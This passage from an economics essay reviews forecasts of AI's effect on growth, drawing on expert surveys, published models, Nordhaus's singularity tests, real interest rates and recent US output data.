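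Participants also forecast growth under three scenarios for AI's abilities by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and finishes years of research in months or days. Robots can wash dishes and fix the plumbing in any home. AI has to do all this as cheaply and reliably as people do now, but companies don't have to have adopted it yet.

| Median forecast of yearly growth | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
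|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The median economist expected almost no change from the American economy's growth of about 2.4% a year over the previous five years. That was slightly more optimistic than most official and private forecasts, which were about 2% a year for the rest of the decade. The economists expected AI to keep advancing, and on average gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%. They explained their growth forecasts mainly by slow adoption, and also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

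The forecasts for the rapid scenario are more surprising. In the growth models of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu, machines that can do nearly all human work could push growth above 30% a year. The rapid scenario assumes machines almost that capable, yet the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year.

The economists seem to have thought explosive growth very unlikely, although Karger and colleagues did not ask them for its probability. In the economists' combined forecast, growth in the late 2040s had only a 10% chance of exceeding 8.4% a year, even with rapid AI progress. Since the rapid scenario had a 14% chance, the chance of both was about 1.4%. This leaves out the possibility that AI progresses more slowly until 2030 and transforms the economy later. The AI specialists were more open to extremes, and in their combined forecast for the rapid scenario, there was at least a 10%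 chance of growth of 10% or more.

The economists surveyed did not forecast growth between 2030 and 2045. If AI tripled output during the 2030s and growth then settled at 3.5%, an economist who foresaw this would have given the same forecast for 2045–49 as one who expected 3.5% throughout. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than the economists' main forecasts would, but this calculation assumes that growth changes smoothly between the two forecast periods. The survey is therefore better evidence about lasting effects on growth than about a large, sudden change in the level of output.

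The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, describes the 69 participants as "leading economists" in its summary. More than a third had published in one of the field's top five journals, but only two came from the group the researchers had picked for being well known. The survey closed before ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply in 2026.

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school polls more prominent economists, but asks much simpler questions. Towards the end of 2025, it asked its American and European panels whether AI would lead to "a substantial increase" in the growth of income per person over the next ten years. According to the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, the answers, weighted by how confident each economist was, were nearly the same on both sides of the Atlantic:

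| | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American panel | 4% | 42% | 47% | 8% |
| European panel | 2% | 42% | 50% | 6% |

The question does not define "substantial". Olivier Blanchard agreed with the statement and thought AI would more likely than not add at least half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth. That would be very welcome in a rich country, but it is far from explosive growth. Acemoglu disagreed, writing in his comment for the Clark Center that the applications needed for substantial growth did not exist yet and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them.

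People who build AI expect much more of the technology than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff, but only 39% of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. But Anthropic's staff do the kind of work AI is best at, and people who expect very capable AI don't necessarily expect fast growth. The AI specialists in Karger's study gave the same median forecast for growth up to 2030 as the economists did.

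### Why published forecasts are so far apart

Published forecasts vary far more than the survey medians. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Ten of them are 1.5 percentage points or less, and two are between 2.5 and 3. The last two are 18 and 30, with nothing in between. (These two are really forecasts of total growth, so the extra growth would be a few points lower.)

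Most of the low forecasts estimate how much AI will save on work that people already do. Three of them, from the European Central Bank, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and an IMF study of Europe, borrowed parts of Acemoglu's calculation. The IMF study used his figures for the share of affected tasks worth automating and for the saving in labour costs. The three forecasts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an error in Acemoglu's figures would affect more than one of them.

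Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek reached a middling estimate by combining a one-time gain in productivity with a lasting increase in its growth rate. They assumed that AI would make knowledge workers 30% more productive, and that knowledge work makes up 60% of the economy. Multiplying the two gives an 18% gain, which they spread over ten years. They then added one percentage point to annual growth for faster innovation. Output would nearly double over 20 years, compared with a rise of about a third without AI.

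The two highest forecasts assume that machines eventually do all or most work. Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated that growth would reach about 18% a year if machines learned to do every task within 20 years. Epoch AI's model gives annual growth of 30% by 2035 with its standard settings, but Ege Erdil, who led the work, said he did not expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years.

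Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this and concluded the opposite. Their survey asked economists to consider the same scenario of rapid AI progress, and they still disagreed. A quarter of them gave that scenario less than a 7% chance and a quarter gave it 20% or more, but by a rough calculation, moving from 7% to 20% raises expected growth in the late 2040s by only about 0.15 percentage points. The effect is small because the median economist thought rapid progress would add little more than one point to growth. By contrast, the typical economist's own range for growth under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

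The two conclusions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Cunningham compared published models, some of which assume that machines take over all work. The rapid scenario does not specify how much of the economy would use the machines, so two economists could accept it and still have very different economies in mind.

Anthropic's interactive tool lets users explore such differences by choosing how capable AI becomes, how quickly companies adopt it, whether it helps or replaces workers, and how easily people who lose their jobs find new ones. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) reports that the mildest scenario raises growth slightly and has little effect on workers. In the most extreme one, GDP grows at more than seven times its current pace, nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones. Seven times the recent American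 rate is about 17% a year, which would win the bet for MacAskill's side but is well short of 30%. Anthropic does not say which scenario is more likely. Its co-founder Jack Clark told NPR that he expects AI to become extremely good but to spread through the economy more slowly.

### Nordhaus's tests

Forecasts depend on judgment, so the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in existing data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he considered two ways information technology could make growth keep accelerating.

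One depends on what people buy. If they spend a growing share of their income on computing and information as these get cheaper, the fastest-improving part of the economy also becomes the largest, and overall growth speeds up. This is the opposite of Baumol's cost disease. The other depends on how things are made. If computers can easily replace workers, so that the elasticity of substitution is above 1, companies will keep adding computers without running into diminishing returns. Several things should then happen:

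- Productivity and wages grow faster and faster.
- The owners of capital receive a growing share of income, which eventually approaches 100%.
- The stock of capital grows faster than output.
- Computers and software make up more and more of that capital.

Nordhaus counted five of his seven tests as showing no sign of a singularity. In the other two, the trends were moving toward one, but so slowly that extending them put it about a century away or more.

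Newer figures are similar. Karger and colleagues put recent growth at 1.9% a year for output per hour and 1% for total factor productivity. Workers in American businesses receive about 55% of what those businesses produce. The median economist in the survey expects this share to fall to 50% by 2050, or to 45% with rapid AI progress. Even at the faster rate, it would take about 130 years to fall from 55% to zero. Jones and Tonetti found that the share of business income going to the owners of computers has fallen since the late 1990s, whereas Nordhaus's second route requires it to rise.

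These tests work best if the economy approaches a singularity gradually. They would give much less warning if machines took over many jobs at about the same time, as Hanson thought they might. Workers' share of income could then hold steady for decades before falling sharply.

### What interest rates imply

Financial market prices depend on what investors expect, so they might give an earlier sign. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill everyone, so borrowers would have to offer a higher return to attract savings.

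The first half of the argument uses the same equation as Hanson's supply of capital, r = p + a g. Suppose people want 1% a year for waiting (p) and a is 1. A woman who has an income of $50,000 and expects it to grow by 2% a year (g) will lend $1,000 for ten years if she gets back about $1,350 after inflation, a return (r) of about 3% a year. If she instead expects growth of 10% a year, she expects an income of about $130,000 after ten years, when an extra dollar will be worth much less to her than it is now. She will therefore want about $2,870 back, a return of 11% a year.

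Investors who expected such rates before others did could profit. A government bond that pays $1,000 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, costs about $477 when the real interest rate is 2.5%. If the rate rose to 5%, the price would fall to about $231. Anyone confident that explosive growth was coming could borrow such bonds, sell them, and buy them back for about half the price after rates rose. Chow and his co-authors took the low rates of the time as evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades.

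Thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds paid a real return of about 1.5% in early 2023 and about 2.5% during 2025. Taken literally, the equation implies that consumption per person is expected to grow by 1.5% a year when the return is 2.5%, which is an ordinary rate of growth.

However, interest rates are a poor guide to unlikely outcomes. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that they will be so rich in 30 years that a 30-year bond's payment will be nearly worthless to them, and a 90% chance of normal growth. They will pay about 10% less for the bond than if they were sure of normal growth. Spread over 30 years, this raises its yearly return by only 0.35 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among the other things that move interest rates. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive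 growth, but they are also consistent with investors seeing a 10% chance of it.

By the same calculation, belief in explosive growth would have had to rise from zero to about 26% to explain the whole percentage-point rise in long-term rates since 2023. But government borrowing and central bank policy also affect these rates, and companies that borrow to build data centres push them up even if nobody expects a singularity.

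Economists also disagree about the direction of the effect. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe the view that AI raises the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down, because companies invest more and households save less. They contrast it with the view of Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh and Stephen Miran that AI will hold down costs and inflation. The asset manager PIMCO sees little support in past data for the idea that AI will push neutral rates up. In February 2026, the Clark Center (2026) asked economists about the effect over the next two years. Almost 60% expected AI to lower inflation and the neutral rate by less than 0.2 points, according to a press report quoted in the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. A poll about the next two years gives little idea of what the economists expect for the 2040s.

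A more basic objection is that the equation describes an average person, and the gains from AI may not go to average people. Workers who fear for their jobs might save more, which would lower interest rates even while total output was growing quickly. Some investors may also never have considered the question. Chow and his co-authors would answer that a few well-funded investors are enough to move prices, but a trade that might take 20 years to pay off is hard to hold, and investors would receive the profits when they needed the money least.

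Share prices are even harder to interpret. When the Clark Center asked whether AI would substantially raise growth, the Stanford economist Pete Klenow replied that stock prices seemed to imply that it would. High share prices suggest that investors expect large profits from AI, but a few companies could earn those profits at the expense of others, without much extra growth. Explosive growth would also raise interest rates, making future profits worth less today, so share prices as a whole might not rise.

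### What output shows so far

AI has so far had little visible effect on total output. World output grows by about 3% a year, and American growth is close to its recent average. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the American evidence up to about June 2026 for the Federal Reserve Board. They found that investment in data centres had climbed sharply, memory chips had become more expensive, and AI model companies had grown fast enough to account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. But AI's effect on productivity across the economy appeared small. Productivity growth had picked up, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI.

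These figures are evidence against forecasts of an early and gradual acceleration, such as Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, in which growth is well above the recent American rate from the start. They are much weaker evidence against a sudden jump of the kind Hanson's growth modes allow. Suppose AI produces 0.3% of a country's output and triples its production every year. It adds only 0.6 percentage points to growth in the first year, which could look like an ordinary good year, then about 1.8 points in the second and more than five in the third. Growth would then be faster than the country had ever seen, and statisticians might still be revising the figures for the first year.

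Whether the third year turns out like this depends on whether AI can keep taking on new work as its share of the economy rises. Today's growth figures provide almost no evidence about this, because AI is still too small for the rest of the economy to limit its growth.
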